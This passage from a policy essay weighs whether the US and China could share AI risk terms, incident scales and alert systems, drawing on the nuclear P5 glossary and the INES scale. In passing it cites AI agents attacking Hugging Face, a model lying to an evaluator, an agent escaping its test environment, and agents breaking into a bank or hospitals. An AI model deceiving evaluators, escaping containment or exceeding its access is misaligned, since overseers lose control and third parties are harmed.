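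The gaps are largest where policy differs. The glossary's section on strategic policy has a single entry, for nuclear parity. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reports a talk by Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua, who listed important terms that the glossary lacked. These included "deterrence", which means using nuclear weapons to preserve the status quo, and "threat". Li said that Americans see a threat when someone has both the ability and the intention to harm them, while Chinese experts think in terms of security challenges, which can include any dangerous situation, even corruption at home.

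That disagreement could easily recur with AI. Suppose an American company builds a model that can break into power grids and keeps it for defensive testing. An American official may see no threat to China because there is no hostile intention, while a Chinese official may see a serious security challenge because the ability exists. A glossary entry for "dangerous capability" would help them only if it specified whether intention counts.

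Still, the five governments resumed work on the nuclear glossary in 2019 and finished another 60 terms in 2021, according to the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022). The additions included the dismantling of warheads, a new chapter on verification, and three more terms on strategic policy, none of which was deterrence. China submitted the new edition to the United Nations on behalf of all five states, with a short covering paper (P5, 2021).

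The glossary is good evidence that rivals can agree on technical terms and that Beijing will put years of work into such a project. It is also evidence that rivals leave out the terms they disagree about most. In an AI glossary, "model weights" and "training compute" should be easy to agree on, while "human control" and "catastrophic risk" would probably be among the last terms added, if at all.

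### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) grades incidents that have already happened. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed it in 1990. It first covered nuclear installations and was later extended to the transport of radioactive material and other sources of radiation (IAEA, 2009). The scale is meant to tell the public and the media quickly and consistently how serious an event is, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual*.

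The scale runs from level 0, for events with no safety significance, to level 7, a major accident. *Fukushima* (Hirsch, 2011) lists levels 1–3 as anomalies and incidents and levels 4–7 as accidents. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Each country rates its own events and announces the result, as Japan's Ministry of the Environment explains, and no international inspector assigns the level.

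Unlike the AI schemes, INES is a single scale of eight levels used by countries with different reactors, laws and political systems, and a journalist can look up what level 5 means. Its weaknesses became clear in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan.

A month after the accident, Japan's regulator replaced its separate level 5 ratings for three reactors with a single provisional level 7 (NucNet, *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, 2011). Treating the reactors as one event explains only part of the change, because three equal accidents are together three times as severe as one, while two levels represent a hundredfold increase. Higher estimates of the release must account for most of it.

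The new rating caused another dispute because it put Fukushima on the same level as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, although the regulator estimated that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material. A tenfold difference normally corresponds to one level, but level 7 is the highest, so the scale could not show it. Merrifield (2011), a former American nuclear regulator, noted in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* that the announcement heightened international concern about the accident.

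An AI scale would have the same problems. Officials would have to decide whether the 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face caused one incident or many. The top level would also group large accidents with pandemics, as TC260's level 5 might. Engineers using INES could at least compare releases of radioactive material in a common unit, but there is no similar unit for a stolen model, a hospital shutdown and a lie told to an evaluator.

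Governments agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents before they had a common scale for rating them. They adopted a convention on early notification in 1986, after Chernobyl, and experts designed the INES scale four years later. The convention requires a country to report an accident if a release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. This supports the case for narrow tasks, because governments can agree on a simple trigger for alerts whether or not they later agree on a full set of levels.

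### Can outsiders check a level?

A shared risk level is of little use if each government can assign whatever grade it likes. Levy and Perl find that the EU, the US and China neither define acceptable risk in numbers nor provide a technical method for checking it. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

Testing alone can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. If a system has no failures in *n* random trials, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is practical for a chatbot. Showing a rate below one in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aviation engineers therefore also rely on software whose design they can trace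 step by step, and nobody can yet trace a large language model's design that way.

The practical test can also give inconsistent results. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. If a Chinese and an American laboratory put the same 1,000 harmful requests to one model in slightly different formats, 50–200 of the answers might change. One laboratory could then pass the model and the other fail it, even if both tested honestly. Levy and Perl's statistical method measures random failures and doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which are the main worry with weapons and hacking.

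The nuclear comparison makes matters look worse, because radioactive material drifts across borders, while a dangerous model inside a company's data centre gives off nothing that a foreign laboratory could measure. A Swedish power station alerted the world to Chernobyl. During the Fukushima accident, Hirsch used French and Austrian estimates of the release to argue in a review for Greenpeace that the accident already deserved level 7, almost three weeks before Japan's regulator agreed.

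Supporters of joint work can partly answer this by noting that outsiders can download and test open-weight models, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's. But this mainly allows checks on Chinese models, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models while the leading American ones are mostly closed. Beijing would have little reason to accept a system in which foreigners could check its companies' grades but it could not check those of American companies. It would be fairer for both sides to agree on a test format, run the test on their own models and let a laboratory in another country repeat a sample.

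On present evidence, outsiders can check some test results but not an overall risk level, so a common limit on what companies may build couldn't be trusted for now. The two sides could still exchange test methods, which are useful to each even if the other lies about its results.

### Would a government report its own serious incident?

A government that admits to a serious incident may look incompetent, reveal a secret programme or give its rival an argument for sanctions. The nuclear record is discouraging. The British think tank BASIC (2015) recounts that France, Britain and the United States agreed in 2009 to respond jointly to accidents with nuclear weapons, but China and Russia did not feel able to join. By 2015 there was no known further work on the idea. The same five governments went on to finish a glossary, so they could agree on terms without agreeing on a joint response to accidents.

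The United States has also kept dangers secret. Its National Security Agency knew of a serious flaw in Windows for years and used it for spying. The agency told Microsoft in 2017, after hackers had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Other hackers then used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals and Chinese universities. An agency that discovered a powerful new hacking ability in an AI model would also be tempted to keep it secret.

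Whether silence about an incident is better for a government than admission depends largely on the chance of discovery. Suppose that admitting an incident causes 10 points of embarrassment and a failed cover-up causes 50. If the chance of discovery is *q*, silence causes 50*q* points on average, so admission is better once *q* is above 20%. An AI agent that has already broken into a foreign bank might have a 60% chance of discovery. Silence would then cause 30 points on average, so the government should report the incident. An agent that escaped its test environment but never left the company's network might have a 5% chance. Silence would then cause 2.5 points on average, so the government will probably say nothing.

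The figures are invented, but they suggest that an alert system would work much better for attacks that have reached the other country than for near misses at home. This is a serious limit because near misses often give the earliest warning. The figures also suggest that better outside checks would encourage more honest reporting, because unreported incidents would be more likely to be discovered.

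Sun answers that early contact helps establish facts and intentions when miscalculation is the main danger. A government whose AI agent is attacking a rival's hospitals has a strong reason to explain that it didn't order the attack. The two sides could strengthen this incentive by agreeing that an alert is not an admission of fault and needs no risk level when officials first send it. Fukushima's rating rose by two levels in a month, and officials who waited for the right grade before warning anyone would often be too late.

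Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher, thinks the two governments could easily set up such a mechanism but doubts that they will use it effectively. His doubt is reasonable. Regular drills would be a better test than another statement because they would show whether anyone answers.

### Does rivalry outweigh the shared interest?

Berger and Chalmers concluded in 2014 that the main obstacle to nuclear cooperation was the relationship between the nuclear powers themselves, which increasingly put military and political advantage ahead of their common interest. The five powers used common headings in their reports that year, but the headings were so general that they did little to build confidence. China wrote mostly about its policy and left out the size of its arsenal. Someone comparing two AI frameworks today may similarly find "loss of control" listed in both but few comparable numbers.

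Later events mostly support their pessimism. The United Nations' *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference as Positions Harden* (2015) reported that the 2015 conference that received the glossary ended without an agreed text. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that the next two conferences, in 2022 and 2026, also ended without one, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Des Browne, the former British defence secretary who first proposed the five-power talks, came to call them "a cartel" because he was disappointed with their progress on disarmament (European Leadership Network, 2020).

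AI rivalry may be harder to contain because companies compete as well as governments. Harjani expects the alert system to do little to change the competition, since companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Zeng describes a security dilemma in which each side's progress frightens the other, with ChatGPT alarming Beijing and DeepSeek's success then alarming Washington. Talks can also serve the rivalry. Chow reports Jeannette Chu's argument that they help Washington understand China's weaknesses.

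But rivals have often cooperated to avoid accidents while continuing to compete. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, during an arms race, and Qi notes that scholars have discussed it as a model for AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) finds that Chinese discussion of military AI is more about catching up with the United States than overtaking it, and argues that both countries need to help reduce the risks of a race. Restraint could be easier if China doesn't expect to win outright, but a country that is catching up also has good reason to reject any limit that would keep it in second place.

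How much rivalry matters therefore depends on what the two sides try to do together.

| Joint task | Common risk level needed? | Outside checks needed? | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about attacks that cross a border | No, only a trigger | Few, because the victim can see the attack | Some knowledge of weaknesses |
| Exchange of test methods | No | No | Ideas for attacks or for training its own models |
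| Public scale for past incidents | Yes | Some | Propaganda from the other side's high grades |
| Limit on what a model may be able to do | Yes, at least one agreed line | Many | A lead, if it can cheat unnoticed |

Shared terms are already nearly good enough for alerts and for exchanging test methods, where the gains from cheating are small. The case that they amount to common ground is weakest on capability limits, because a government would have to give up a possible advantage based on a risk grade it couldn't check. Bengio, Yao and the other scientists have agreed on where some of those limits should be, but unlike governments, they don't have to worry about losing a race if the other side crosses them.
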